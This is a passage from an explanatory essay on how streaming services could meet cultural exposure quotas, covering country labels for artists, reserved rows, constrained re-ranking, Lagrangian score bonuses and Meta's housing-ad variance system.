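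Under Abramson's alternative, the CRTC would have given companies 45 days to describe, on the public record, the data fields they already use. It would also have asked how best to publish its list of certified programs in a form that software can read, with standard identification numbers. A working group would then have produced six reports in three years, covering labels, consumption, and availability and discoverability, for both video and audio. Abramson acknowledged that large companies can dominate such groups and that an early standard can lock in mistakes, so he wanted a standard that the group could revise.

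His argument about labels is stronger than the majority's. The majority had a good reason not to impose targets yet, but it doesn't justify delaying a usable list of works that the government has already certified. His argument about metrics is weaker. Under his own timetable, the reports on discoverability would have come last, after as much as three years, so some services might have had to make commitments without them anyway.

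### The same songs with different labels

*Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much the choice of label can matter. It repeats a 2022 study by Lesota and colleagues, who used data from Last.fm, a website popular with music enthusiasts, and reported that some recommenders favoured local music and others worked against it. Matrosova, Louail and colleagues used data from the streaming service Deezer, where some of them worked. They took 10,000 random users each from France, Germany and Brazil, who had played about 4 million streams in March 2019.

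The researchers tested the same two recommenders as the earlier study. ItemKNN suggests songs similar to those a user has already played, judging similarity by what other users play. NeuMF uses a neural network to learn which users and songs go together. For each user, they subtracted the local share of the user's listening history from the local share of the recommendations, then averaged the differences. A positive average means the recommender offers a larger share of local music than people already play.

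On the Last.fm data, NeuMF was biased against local music in all three countries. On the Deezer data, with the same source of labels and ten recommendations per user, both recommenders were biased towards local music in every country. Other choices could also change the direction of the bias, including the number of songs recommended and whether the researchers trained the model on one country's users or on everyone. Some results for NeuMF varied from one training run to the next.

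The researchers then changed only the labels. They compared the country where an artist is mainly active, the country the artist comes from (both from Deezer's records), and the country listed in MusicBrainz, a volunteer-edited music encyclopedia. In each cell below, the first figure is the local share of labelled streams, and the second is the local share of all streams.

| Source of the label | France | Germany | Brazil |
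|---|---|---|---|
| Country of activity | 50% / 38% | 40% / 24% | 48% / 19% |
| Country of origin | 34% / 26% | 30% / 18% | 37% / 13% |
| MusicBrainz | 38% / 29% | 33% / 23% | 38% / 14% |

The same month of French listening could therefore be counted as anywhere from 26% to 50% local. A service with a 35% target could pass or fail with no change in what its users played. The range for Brazil was even wider because no source had labels for more than 41% of the streams there.

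In Germany, the choice of label reversed the finding about NeuMF. The model under-recommended local music when artists were labelled by country of activity, but over-recommended it when they were labelled by country of origin. This can happen because a new label can change the local share of a listener's plays and the local share of her recommendations by different amounts. Suppose 30% of her plays and 40% of her recommendations are by artists from Germany, a bias of plus 10 points. Relabelling by country of activity might count many foreign-born Berlin musicians in her plays as local, raising that share to 45%, but none in her recommendations. The bias would then be minus 5 points, with the same recommender.

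A country label also cannot replace a language label. The ten songs that French Deezer users played most included one in French by Angèle, who is Belgian, and one in English by David Guetta, who is French. A quota for French artists would count Guetta's song but not Angèle's, and a quota for songs in French would do the opposite.

The study used listening data from 2019 and two research models, so it does not show whether Deezer or any other service favours local music today. The recommenders now in use are far more sophisticated. But the finding about labels still applies, because a better recommender would also need an outside source for each singer's country. Matrosova and colleagues recommended improving the labels before testing more recommenders.

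### Twenty wrong labels

Far smaller errors can decide whether a service meets a quota. A video service with 1,000 titles, 280 of them actually European, would have a true share of 28%, below the EU minimum of 30%. If it labelled all 280 correctly, 20 false positives (titles wrongly labelled as European) among the other 720 would raise its reported share to 30%. That is a false-positive rate of 20/720, or about 2.8%. For a true share *p* and a required share *q*, the false-positive rate needed to reach the quota is (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

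Twenty doubtful co-productions would be enough. Missing some European titles would offset part of the effect. If the service also missed 2.8% of them, or about eight, it would report 29.2%. But a company just under the line has much more reason to search for European titles it has missed than to re-examine the doubtful ones it has already counted.

Wrong labels can do much more damage under an exposure quota, because users see some titles far more than others. Suppose the 280 European titles get 1,000 impressions each, and the 20 mislabelled ones are popular thrillers that get 10,000 each. The thrillers are under 7% of the titles labelled European, but they supply 42% of the impressions that count toward the quota. A recommender that had to meet the quota while losing as little engagement as possible would recommend the thrillers first.

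## Reserved places and re-ranking

A service that knows which works qualify can meet an exposure quota without changing the model that scores them. It can reserve places for qualifying works, or it can let the model score everything and then re-rank the list until it contains enough of them. In both cases the quota is a hard constraint, meaning every accepted page must meet it, no matter how much this reduces engagement.

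### Setting places aside

A catalogue quota reserves a share of the titles a service offers, and a national authority can reduce even that share. *Cuota obra europea 2022-2023*, a report by Spain's markets regulator, the CNMC, helps explain the low European share on Disney+. The Dutch media authority, which supervises Disney+, had granted it a partial exemption, with minimums of 10% for 2022, 15% for 2023 and 2024, and 25% for 2025. The European share in Spain in 2022 was 14% on Disney+, 34% on Netflix, 36% on HBO Max and 40.6% on Prime Video.

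A named row reserves part of the page. The service admits only qualifying works to the row, and the ranker sorts them for each viewer as usual. The shipyard film then competes only with other European titles, so it no longer matters that the Leipzig viewer is four times as likely to start the crime series. The row's position still matters. A European row in second position fills five of the 25 places that most Netflix users engage with (five titles in each of five rows), or 20%, but in sixth position it fills none.

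Fixed slots are single places reserved for qualifying works inside ordinary rows. A service could reserve the third, sixth and ninth places of every row and fill each with the highest-scoring qualifying work it has not yet used. This comes closer to the mixing that the CRTC wants. But the service has to fill each slot even when the available works score poorly. If the best qualifying thriller has only the fortieth-highest score for a viewer, it still gets third place.

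### What the services say they do

The fullest accounts come from Canada, where companies had to answer a regulator's questions in public. In the CRTC's *Transcript, Hearing 3 July 2025* (2025), John Murphy, the head of Amazon Music in Canada, said his team sets aside space on the home page. Every customer sees one placement, "Featured This Week", regardless of taste. The team does not override the algorithm that produces search results and recommendations. Commissioner Paquette asked what would be wrong with giving French, Indigenous or Canadian music more weight in that algorithm, and Murphy replied that touching it would not be healthy for the customer experience.

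Murphy also said that Amazon receives about 100,000 songs a day and that rights holders do not tell it where the artists come from. He confirmed that the company had no data on how much French-language or Indigenous music its customers hear. This lack of data helps explain why reserved places appeal to services, since a small team can choose a few playlists by hand, whereas re-ranking needs a label on every candidate.

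Amazon's video service works similarly. Magda Grace, who runs Prime Video in Canada, listed carousels for Canadian film and television, Quebec productions, Indigenous stories and programs in French. In the CRTC's *Transcription, Audience du 26 juin 2025* (2025), Apple described "Made-Nous", a permanent section of Canadian titles in its television app. Viewers can reach it from the main landing pages. It includes works made by or starring Canadians and works shot in Canada, a much looser test than official certification.

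Spotify relies on playlists. According to the CRTC's *Transcription, Audience du 29 septembre 2025* (2025), its local editors maintain more than 100 Canadian ones, and over a quarter of its users in Quebec listen to its playlists featuring French-language music. Spotify also planned to open a "Canada Hub" in 2026, but warned that new obligations might put such work on hold. Listeners have to open playlists and hubs, so these have the same weakness as a row far down the page.

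Spotify told the CRTC that promotion mandates "interfere with the natural connection between artists and audiences". Yet its Discovery Mode lets artists and labels select songs for promotion in some playlists in exchange for, as the CRTC's chair put it, 30% of their royalties. Spotify stressed that this affects only a small number of playlists and none of its flagship personalized ones. Even so, Spotify already lets outsiders' priorities influence some of what listeners hear, so its objection must be about who sets those priorities and how far they reach.

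Netflix has told regulators less. In May 2025 it dropped off the schedule of a CRTC hearing on the definition of Canadian content (Castanet, *CRTC kicks off CanCon hearing as big streamers cancel appearances*). In Spain, the CNMC received catalogue figures for Netflix, Disney+, Prime Video and HBO Max from the foreign authorities that supervise them, but nothing about prominence. *National regulator assesses the level of compliance with European works quotas* (Gallo Buenaga and García Leiva, 2025) concluded from the CNMC's report that these services made limited efforts to ensure prominence. The missing data don't establish that, since a service may have done nothing or its answer may not have been passed on. The paper also says the services nominally meet the 30% quota, but the figure for Disney+ was 14%.

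Some of the data that services did supply are inconsistent. Acorn TV, which streams mostly British drama, reported that European works made up 84% of its catalogue and 0% of its home page. It also reported that European works stayed on the home page for an average of 366 days, a day longer than in the catalogue.

Netflix's engineers have described software that can fix a row in place, and most of its homepages have a European or national section. Neither fact shows that Netflix fixes that section's position or re-ranks its ordinary rows to reach a given share of European works.

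Canada's ban on prescribing algorithms also steers the discussion towards reserved places, because a regulator can describe a row or a banner without mentioning an algorithm, which is harder to do with re-ranking. The CRTC's chair, Vicky Eatrides, cited the ban to members of parliament, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Streaming services told Nordicity that quotas or interference with recommendations might backfire.

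### The constrained ranking problem

Re-ranking starts with the ranker's scores. In an invented example, a row has ten places and there are 13 scored candidates for the Leipzig viewer. The nine that do not qualify have scores of 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.105. The four that qualify have scores of 0.17, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.05. The service wants the ten works with the highest total score that include at least three qualifying works.

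For each candidate *i*, let *s*ᵢ be its score. Let *q*ᵢ be 1 if it qualifies and 0 if it does not, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the service shows it and 0 if it does not. The problem is to

maximize Σ *s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

subject to Σ *x*ᵢ = 10, Σ *q*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≥ 3, and every *x*ᵢ being either 0 or 1.

This is an integer program, because a work is either in the row or out of it. The linear version lets each *x*ᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means the service shows the work on half of the viewer's visits. Linear programs are generally much easier to solve. In this simple problem, if the required count is a whole number, at least one of the best answers to the linear version consists of whole numbers, so the service loses nothing by using it.

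The two versions differ under a 25% rule, because a row of ten cannot contain two and a half works. The integer version has to round up to three qualifying works. The linear version shows two on half of visits and three on the other half, which lowers the total ranking score less but leaves half of the individual pages below 25%.

Neither version needs a sophisticated solver here. A greedy algorithm, which takes the cheapest available step each time, finds the best answer:

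1. Sort all candidates by score and put the top ten in the row.
2. Count the qualifying works. If there are enough, stop.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring work that does not qualify, and add the highest-scoring qualifying work from outside the row.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If no qualifying work remains outside the row, report that the rule is impossible to meet.
5. Sort the final ten by score.

Without a rule, the row contains all nine non-qualifying works and the qualifying work with a score of 0.17, for a total score of 1.465. To reach three qualifying works, the algorithm first replaces the work scoring 0.105 with one scoring 0.09, which lowers the total by 0.015. It then replaces the work scoring 0.11 with one scoring 0.08, which lowers it by another 0.03. The total falls by 0.045 to 1.42, or about 3%. If each score is the expected number of plays, the service loses 45 plays out of 1,465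 for every thousand times it shows the row.

| Minimum share | Qualifying works shown | Total score | Cost of the last swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.465 | none |
| 20% | 2 | 1.450 | 0.015 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.420 | 0.030 |
| 40% | 4 | 1.350 | 0.070 |
| 50% | impossible | – | – |

The greedy answer is the best one because the highest-scoring row with exactly three qualifying works consists of the top three of those and the top seven of the others, which is the row the algorithm picks. The algorithm can fail when rules overlap. Suppose a row needs one more work in French and one more by an independent producer. Adding the highest-scoring French work would lower the row's total score by 0.02, and adding the highest-scoring independent work would lower it by another 0.02, but adding a third work that is both would lower it by only 0.03. An algorithm that deals with one rule at a time may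 add the first two works and lose 0.04 instead of 0.03.

A constraint's shadow price is the engagement lost by tightening it by one unit, which here means requiring one more qualifying work. Requiring three works instead of two lowers engagement by 0.03, and requiring four instead of three would lower it by 0.07. A constraint is binding if the service would choose a better-scoring row without it. The 30% rule is binding, but the 10% rule is not, because the row already contains one qualifying work and abolishing the rule would not increase engagement.

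The shadow price is more useful in a negotiation than the total loss. A regulator who knew only that a 30% quota causes a 3% loss might expect a 40% quota to cause a loss of about 4%. In this example the loss is almost 8%, because the only qualifying work left is a poor match for the viewer. The shadow price also varies between viewers, and may be zero for somebody who loves French films.

These losses are the ranker's predictions, however, and it has little data on works it has rarely shown. If it underestimates the shipyard film, the true loss from including the film is smaller than the calculated one. The sum also treats each work separately, so it does not account for the fact that a tenth crime series may add little to a row that already has nine.

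### Top places and bottom places

Until now the order of the ten works has not mattered, so the service could put all three qualifying works last. Weighting exposure by position penalizes this. Another common choice of weights gives place *r* a weight of 1/log₂(*r* + 1), so first place has a weight of 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place about 0.29. The ten weights add up to 4.54. If the three qualifying works come last, they fill 30% of the places but get only 20% of the weighted exposure. In the first three places they would get 47%.

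In the example, sorting by score puts the three qualifying works in third, ninth and last place, which gives them 24% of the weighted exposure. Whether that counts as a large shortfall depends heavily on the weights.

| Weight of place *r* | Share of the first three places | Share of the last three places |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 30% | 30% |
| 0.97 to the power *r* | 33% | 27% |
| 1/log₂(*r* + 1) | 47% | 20% |
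| 1/*r* | 63% | 11% |

A rule that counts weighted exposure therefore has to specify the weights, which should come from measurements of where users look on the service. If the law leaves the choice to the company, the company can pick flat weights, which count a place at the bottom of the row nearly as much as one at the top.

Another, less obvious disadvantage of weighted exposure is that a service can meet the quota with fewer qualifying works. In the example, it could put the qualifying work scoring 0.17 in first place and the one scoring 0.09 in fifth. Those two places hold 30.5% of the weighted exposure, so two qualifying works would satisfy a 30% rule instead of three. This suits a policy that aims to show every viewer some local work, but a policy meant to give more films a chance would also need a minimum number of works.

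### Solving the problem in a twentieth of a second

Once places have different weights, the service must choose the order of the works as well as the works themselves. A list of 50 items has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, and the service has to choose one while the page loads. Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues (2026) dealt with a problem of this kind in *Fast and Feasible*. They wanted to increase revenue from paid promotion at Avito, a Russian classified ads site, without making search results worse. The reordered list had to do at least as well as the existing one on seven measures, such as relevance and fraud protection, with higher places counting for more.

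A cultural quota would fit the same formula. Each qualifying work would have a value of 1 and every other work a value of 0, and the position-weighted total would have to reach 30% of the sum of the weights.

The best exact solver took an average of 0.6 seconds for a list of 50 items, while Avito's limit was 0.05 seconds. The researchers' faster method, PermR, repeatedly swaps neighbouring items. If the list meets all the minimums, PermR swaps a pair in which the lower item would bring in more revenue. If the list falls below a minimum, PermR makes a swap that improves the measure that fell short. It picks pairs at random but favours pairs whose swap would bring a larger gain. With 750 steps, the slowest run took 0.038 seconds.

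On 27,000 logged searches, the exact solution would have raised expected revenue by 4.1% and PermR by 2.6%. Avito then tested PermR for 14 days on 35% of its search traffic, about 56 million queries. Revenue rose by 2.0%, give or take 0.4 percentage points. The gain reached 6% for home and garden goods, but for furniture the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

This is good evidence that a large live service can re-rank under several hard constraints without slowing down, but poor evidence of how much a cultural quota would reduce predicted engagement. One reason is that classified advertisements are unlike films. Another is that Avito set its minimums from its existing results, so the original list always met them and the only question was how much more Avito could earn. Under a binding quota, the original list breaks the rule, and every list that meets the quota has lower predicted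 engagement.

The difference affects the software too. As published, PermR begins by recording the existing list as the best so far, and replaces it only with a permitted list that earns more. If a service sorted its list by predicted engagement and then applied a binding quota, no permitted list could beat the original, so PermR would return the original, which breaks the quota. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by having the program record no list until it finds a permitted one.

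The Chinese video company Bilibili avoids this problem by scoring only lists that follow the rules. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feed in which a list may contain at most two advertisements, with a minimum distance between them. The software generates the ways of inserting advertisements into the list of ordinary videos and discards those that break a rule before a model scores the rest. This works because there are a limited number of ways to place two advertisements. A quota sets a minimum number of works instead of a maximum, so it leaves far more lists to check. A service could make the task manageable by inserting exactly three works, but there are 120 ways to place three works among ten positions, even before the service chooses which three to use.

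### Every viewer or the average viewer

A 30% quota can apply to each viewer's page or to all pages together. Suppose two viewers each see ten works. If one sees six qualifying works and the other sees none, then six of the 20 works, or 30%, qualify. This meets a quota on all pages together but not one on each page.

A service that wants to lose as little engagement as possible will usually prefer a rule on the average across viewers to a rule for each viewer. Under the average rule, it can add qualifying works for the viewers who like them and leave everyone else's pages alone. Suppose the viewer in the ten-place example shares a service with a lover of French cinema, whose best ten works already include five that qualify. Together they see six qualifying works in 20 places, which already meets the average rule, so the service changes nothing and loses no engagement. Under a rule for each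 viewer, the service would lose 0.045 in engagement on the first viewer's row.

The choice depends on the purpose of the law. The average makes sense if the law is meant to help French films find an audience, since the service can choose receptive viewers. But it defeats the purpose of a law meant to ensure that everyone comes across local works, since the service will leave out the people least likely to choose them. The wording of a rule often doesn't settle this. Italy's optional measure of 20% European works among suggestions based on past viewing could be read either way.

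Rules that apply on average require a way to keep count across users. *FARE* (Chinta, Tran and Katukuri, 2026) describes one built at the bank JPMorganChase, where several groups of content had to share the first place on a personalized list. Each group had a target share, measured across all users and days. The model that predicts clicks stays frozen, and a separate layer adjusts its scores. The layer compares each group's share of first places so far with its target, then raises the scores of groups that are behind and lowers those of groups that are ahead. It makes larger corrections when a prediction is uncertain, because overruling such a prediction is likely to do less harm.

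They compared gradual adjustment with a hard quota that moved any group exceeding its share to the bottom of the list. In the simulated data, five groups each had a target of 20%, but their shares ranged from 11.5% to 28% without intervention. The hard quota removed 70% of the total deviation from the targets and reduced position-weighted engagement by an estimated 9.9%. Gradual adjustment removed 90% of the deviation and reduced engagement by 2.6%. With predictions from a model trained on a public dataset of short-video viewing, gradual adjustment removed 92% and reduced engagement by 0.2%.

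The comparison makes hard quotas look worse than they need to, because moving a popular group from first place to last is a drastic way to free one place. An algorithm that moved it to second would probably have lost less. All the losses are also model estimates, since no user saw the reordered lists. The more general lesson is still sound, that a service able to spread its corrections over many visits can make them when the loss is small.

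Because this layer spreads out its corrections and makes them larger as the deadline approaches, a service that was behind on a monthly quota could crowd the last days of the month with qualifying works. That would not satisfy the French rule, which applies at all times. When Chinta and colleagues gave heavy weight to a second goal, showing a variety of categories, the layer's error grew to 26 times its earlier size, and the shares ended up further from the targets than with no intervention.

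### When the shortlist is too short

Re-ranking can only use the candidates that reach it. The ten-place example has only four qualifying candidates, so no algorithm can meet a 50% rule. A service with a huge catalogue may have this problem at much lower quotas. Suppose retrieval passes 100 songs to the ranker, and each has an independent 2% chance of qualifying. Shortlists would then contain two qualifying songs on average, and about two-thirds of them would contain fewer than the three needed to meet a 30% rule for a row of ten.

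Chinta and colleagues acknowledge that fair exposure is infeasible when there are too few candidates. They did not test this case, because their layer displays every candidate and decides only the order. The problem is smaller for a film service whose ranker can score the whole catalogue in one pass, and a catalogue quota helps there by ensuring that the ranker has qualifying titles to rank.

A weak shortlist also increases the loss in score from rules that can still be met. If retrieval in the example had found one more qualifying work, with a score of 0.10, the loss from the 30% rule would have been 0.025 instead of 0.045. A company might attribute the whole 0.045 to the quota, although almost half of it would come from the company's own retrieval models. To measure the quota's own effect, an auditor would have to run retrieval again, looking only for qualifying works, and then repeat the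 re-ranking.

The service also has to decide in advance what to do when a row can't meet the quota. It can search again for qualifying works, fill the gap with works the viewer is unlikely to want, or show the best row it has and record a shortfall. Searching again is best if there is time. If there isn't, recording a shortfall is more honest than adding works that viewers will skip, but a law that requires every page to meet the quota would not allow a shortfall.

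### Works that need an audience to survive

The calculations above treat every display of a lower-scoring work as a loss. That may be wrong over a longer period, since a producer who never reaches an audience may stop producing. *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) models this situation mathematically. On each visit, a platform shows a user the work of one provider. Each provider needs a minimum number of displays in every period, such as a month, and leaves for good if it gets fewer. At first the platform does not know which users like which provider and has to learn this from their reactions.

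One of their examples has two providers and 100 visits a month, half from people who like only the first provider and half from people who like only the second. To stay, the first provider needs 10 displays a month and the second needs 60. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, the second provider gets only about 50 displays a month and soon leaves. After that, only half of the visits satisfy the user. If the platform instead shows the second provider on ten of the monthly visits from the first provider's fans, both providers stay and about 90 of the 100 visits satisfy the user.

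The result reverses if 90 of the visits come from fans of the first provider. Keeping the second provider would then take about 50 visits a month from people who dislike it, and only 50 visits would go well, compared with 90 if the platform let it leave.

Even a provider that normally has enough viewers may need help. If both providers need 40 displays and each has about 50 fans a month, chance alone will push one of them below its minimum in about 3.5% of months. Over 200 months, one is almost certain to leave unless the platform steps in.

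The researchers measure success by regret, the difference between the satisfaction an algorithm achieves and what the best algorithm would achieve if it knew everybody's tastes from the start. They proved that if a platform never shows anyone a less suitable work to keep a provider going, or if it always keeps every provider, its regret in some cases grows in proportion to the number of visits, so it never learns to do better.

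Their own algorithms first learn which providers matter and then support only those. Total regret grows roughly as the number of visits to the power of two-thirds. With a thousand times as many visits, total regret is about a hundred times larger, so average regret per visit falls to about a tenth. The researchers also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in this setting.

Both supporters and opponents of quotas could cite this work. It shows that a platform that maximizes engagement one visit at a time can end up with less engagement over time, so the shadow price of a quota may overstate the long-term loss of engagement. But it favours supporting particular providers over reserving a fixed share for a whole group. Under a 30% quota for European works, three popular thrillers could get all the extra displays while the company behind the shipyard film closed.

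The model is also far simpler than the film business. It assumes that the platform knows each provider's minimum. Ben-Porat and Torkan show that if providers don't disclose this number, regret unavoidably grows in proportion to the number of visits. A film producer may not know the number either, because a licence fee, a grant or an investment obligation can keep a company in business when hardly anyone watches its films.

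## Changing what the recommender optimizes

A service can also pursue an exposure quota by adding a bonus to the predicted engagement of every qualifying work and then letting the recommender rank as usual, with no need to reserve places or repair finished lists. The system then has a tuned objective, which includes a bonus or penalty whose weight engineers can adjust.

### From a quota to a bonus

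The right size for the bonus follows from the constrained ranking problem. There the service picks the works with the highest total score, Σ *s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, subject to at least *R* of them qualifying, Σ *q*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≥ *R*. A method that goes back to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange replaces the condition with a price, λ. The service loses λ points for each qualifying work it falls short and gains λ for each extra one:

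maximize Σ *s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + λ(Σ *q*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − *R*)

Collecting the terms that belong to the same work gives

maximize Σ (*s*ᵢ + λ*q*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ − λ*R*

The last term is the same whichever works the service picks, so the service can ignore it. The problem then reduces to ordinary ranking with λ added to the score of each qualifying work. The Lagrange multiplier λ should be zero if the quota is not binding and should equal the quota's shadow price otherwise.

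In the earlier ten-place example, any bonus between 0.03 and 0.07 selects the same ten works as the 30% rule, though their order may differ. If the service sorts the row by the adjusted scores, a bonus of 0.045 moves the three qualifying works from third, ninth and tenth place to first, seventh and ninth. With the logarithmic position weights, their share of exposure rises from 24% to 36%.

### When tastes, catalogues and viewers differ

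With the right bonus, the two methods select the same works, but their selections diverge when conditions change. A hard constraint keeps the number of qualifying works fixed, however much engagement is lost. A fixed bonus limits the engagement lost on any single swap, so the number of qualifying works can change. Economists study the same choice in pollution policy, between a cap that fixes emissions and a tax that fixes their price.

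Suppose the service keeps its bonus at 0.045 while a wave of interest in crime series raises the score of every non-qualifying work in the row by 0.05. The row would then contain only one qualifying work. The 30% rule would still put three there, but the loss of engagement would rise from 0.045 to 0.145.

The catalogue can also improve. If the service licenses two European films that score 0.15 and 0.13 for the original viewer, her row already contains three qualifying works, and the 30% rule has no effect. The bonus still adds a fourth, which scores 0.09 and replaces a series scoring 0.12. The law does not require this fourth work, though a minister who wants as much local viewing as possible might welcome it.

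The effect of a fixed bonus also depends on the units of the score. If engineers retrain the ranker to predict minutes watched instead of the chance of a play, the same 0.045 bonus goes from a substantial advantage to almost none, and the share of qualifying works drops.

The same bonus also affects viewers differently. A bonus of 0.02 gives the Leipzig viewer two qualifying works in ten, while the lover of French cinema, who had five without any bonus, gets at least five. Together their pages are above 30%, but the Leipzig viewer's page is only at 20%. If the rule applies to the average across viewers, giving everyone the same bonus meets it with the smallest loss in total score. If an extra French film lowered the score of one viewer's page by 0.06 and another's by only 0.01, moving it to the second page would reduce the loss by 0.05, and with a common bonus the recommender already makes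 all such moves. If the rule applies to each viewer's page, each page needs a different bonus, and re-ranking is simpler.

### A bonus that adjusts itself

Engineers can avoid setting the bonus by hand. A controller, a small program that runs alongside the recommender, compares the share of qualifying works so far with the target and updates the bonus at regular intervals:

new bonus = old bonus + step size × (target share − running share), but never below zero

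With a target of 30%, a running share of 26% and a step size of 0.1, the bonus rises by 0.004. If the share later reaches 33%, the bonus falls by 0.003. If tastes and the catalogue don't change and the step size is small enough, the bonus settles near the shadow price without anyone calculating it. The layer at JPMorganChase that raised the scores of groups below their targets works on the same principle.

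If the step size is too small, the service may spend weeks below the target after a popular series arrives. If it is too large, the bonus overshoots, and pages swing between too many French films and too few.

A shortage of qualifying works is a more serious problem. The running share then never reaches the target, so the bonus keeps growing until the page contains every qualifying work on the shortlist, however poorly it suits the viewer. Engineers can cap the bonus to prevent this, but a capped controller may miss the target indefinitely. Even an uncapped controller corrects errors only after they happen, so controllers suit a quota measured over a month much better than one that applies to every page.

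### Putting the weight into training

The bonus can also be applied earlier, as a weight on the training examples. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, studied a constraint that protects whichever group of items the model serves worst. They proved that training under this constraint is equivalent to ordinary training with a different weight for each group. Their method, FairDual, calculates the weights from the multipliers as training proceeds.

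A quota is hard to train for because it applies to all users together, while models learn from small batches of users. Suppose 20% of the works in one batch qualify and 40% in the next. The average is 30%, so a 30% target is met. But a penalty on each batch's shortfall would still apply to the first batch, with no offset from the second, and training would keep pushing the share of qualifying works higher. Xu and colleagues showed, in theory and in a simulation with 1,000 users and 1,000 items, that this kind of error grows as batches get smaller and groups more numerous. A single national quota has only two groups, so the error should be smaller than under a law with separate minimums for French-language, Indigenous and independent works. FairDual did better than the alternatives on three public datasets, which is promising but only weak evidence of how it would perform in a live service.

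Another weakness of a training objective that adds up several rewards is that the model can offset a poor result on one aim with a good result on another. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender, tested on the homepage of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, whose training method uses constraints instead of a sum. The share of its predicted product tags that human raters passed was about 24% higher than for the previous version. This is weak evidence for quotas, because the new version differed in several other ways and its constraints did not involve a required share of displays.

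### Soft penalties and augmented Lagrangians

Engineers can subtract a penalty for missing the target instead of adding a bonus for each qualifying work. A common soft penalty is *w* × *d*², where *d* is the shortfall and *w* is a weight. This penalty leaves some shortfall, because a small miss incurs almost no penalty. If each missing work raises engagement by λ, the optimal shortfall is λ/(2*w*). With λ at 0.05 and *w* at 0.1, rows would fall short by a quarter of a work on average. Each doubling of the weight halves the shortfall without eliminating it.

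An augmented Lagrangian combines the squared penalty with a multiplier. After each round of optimization, the software raises the multiplier in proportion to the remaining shortfall. The multiplier gradually replaces the penalty as the incentive to meet the quota, so the shortfall can shrink to zero without a very large penalty weight *w*.

In theory, then, the augmented Lagrangian should be better at meeting a quota. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, compared the two on Amazon review data covering 500 shoppers and 500 products. Every product had to appear in at least half as many lists as it would if all products appeared equally often. For lists of ten products, that minimum is five lists.

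| List length | Method | Relevance to shoppers | Products below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exact solution | 0.95 | 0% |
| 10 | Augmented Lagrangian | 0.95 | 1–7% |
| 10 | Soft penalty | 0.92 | 0% |
| 25 | Exact solution | 0.94 | 0% |
| 25 | Augmented Lagrangian | 0.94 | 1–5% |
| 25 | Soft penalty | 0.90 | 0% |

The ranges arise because both methods produce fractions, and there are several ways to round a fraction to "show" or "don't show".

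Seputis and colleagues describe the augmented Lagrangian as the stricter method, but in these results the soft penalty met every product's minimum and the augmented Lagrangian did not. The weights probably explain this. In the published formula for the soft penalty, one missing display of one product counts about as much as showing the worst-served shoppers nothing relevant. That weight makes the soft penalty act almost like a hard limit, and it reduced relevance by 3–4%. The weight can apparently matter more than the method. In larger tests, both methods sometimes broke the constraints.

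In the same experiments, guaranteeing exposure for every product barely reduced relevance when each shopper saw one product, because the software could usually find somebody for whom a given product was close to a first choice. But with ten products per shopper, the strictest guarantee reduced relevance by 15–25%. A cultural quota is less demanding than equal exposure for every product, so it should reduce relevance less. The experiments were offline calculations that treated all positions in a list as equally visible.

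### Lists composed one item at a time

Some newer recommenders generate a list item by item, and each choice changes the scores of everything still available. After two slow ballads, a third may score lower than it did at the start. A re-ranker that runs after the list is finished therefore uses scores that no longer apply.

Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, put a controller inside the list instead. At each position, the software picks the item with the highest sum of relevance and bonus. It then updates the bonus:

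λₖ = λ₀ × exp(−η(*n*ₖ − *kR*/*K*))

Here λ₀ is the starting bonus, *n*ₖ is the number of qualifying items in the first *k* places, *R* is the number required in the whole list, *K* is the list's length, and η is the step size. If three tracks in a playlist of ten must qualify and the step size is 1, each non-qualifying track raises the bonus by 35% and each qualifying track halves it. In offline tests, this method put slightly more of the favoured items in first place than other methods did, and fewer further down.

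The researchers, all at Spotify, left the underlying model unchanged because retraining it whenever the aims or the items' attributes change takes a lot of resources. This is a considerable advantage for a cultural quota because the labels are unreliable, and the next playlist can reflect a correction to a singer's nationality without retraining.

The method also has proven limits on how far it can fall short of its target and how much relevance it can lose. A larger step size tightens the limit on the shortfall but can increase the loss of relevance. The target is not a hard constraint, because the method can still fall short of it within that limit.

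A live test covered 600,000 personalized playlists and about a million users in more than 150 countries. The aim was to raise the share of streams going to a chosen set of tracks, which the researchers do not identify "for sensitivity reasons". Compared with playlists optimized only for listening, a fixed bonus raised that share by 3.60% and the self-adjusting bonus raised it by 5.44%. With the self-adjusting bonus, total listening time did not fall and the skip rate rose by 0.16%, compared with 0.42% for the fixed bonus.

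This is the best evidence so far that a music service can steer listening toward a designated group of tracks while losing little engagement. But the change was small. If the tracks had 20% of streams before the test, a rise of 5.44% would take them to about 21.1%. Reaching a legal quota of 30% would take an increase about nine times as large, and each further step would probably lose more engagement than the last. The published results don't connect the chosen tracks with a legal quota.

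### A legal target for housing advertisements

The best-documented case of a company adjusting its objective to meet a legally required exposure target comes from advertising. In June 2022 the United States sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms used characteristics such as race and sex to determine which Facebook users saw housing ads, and the two sides settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to develop what became the Variance Reduction System. The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size. The stronger threat was that the Justice Department could end the settlement and take Meta to court if the new system proved inadequate.

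An advertiser chooses an eligible audience, such as adults who live near a certain city. Meta's algorithms then decide who in that audience sees the advertisement. The system measures the gap between the two groups, which Meta calls the variance:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

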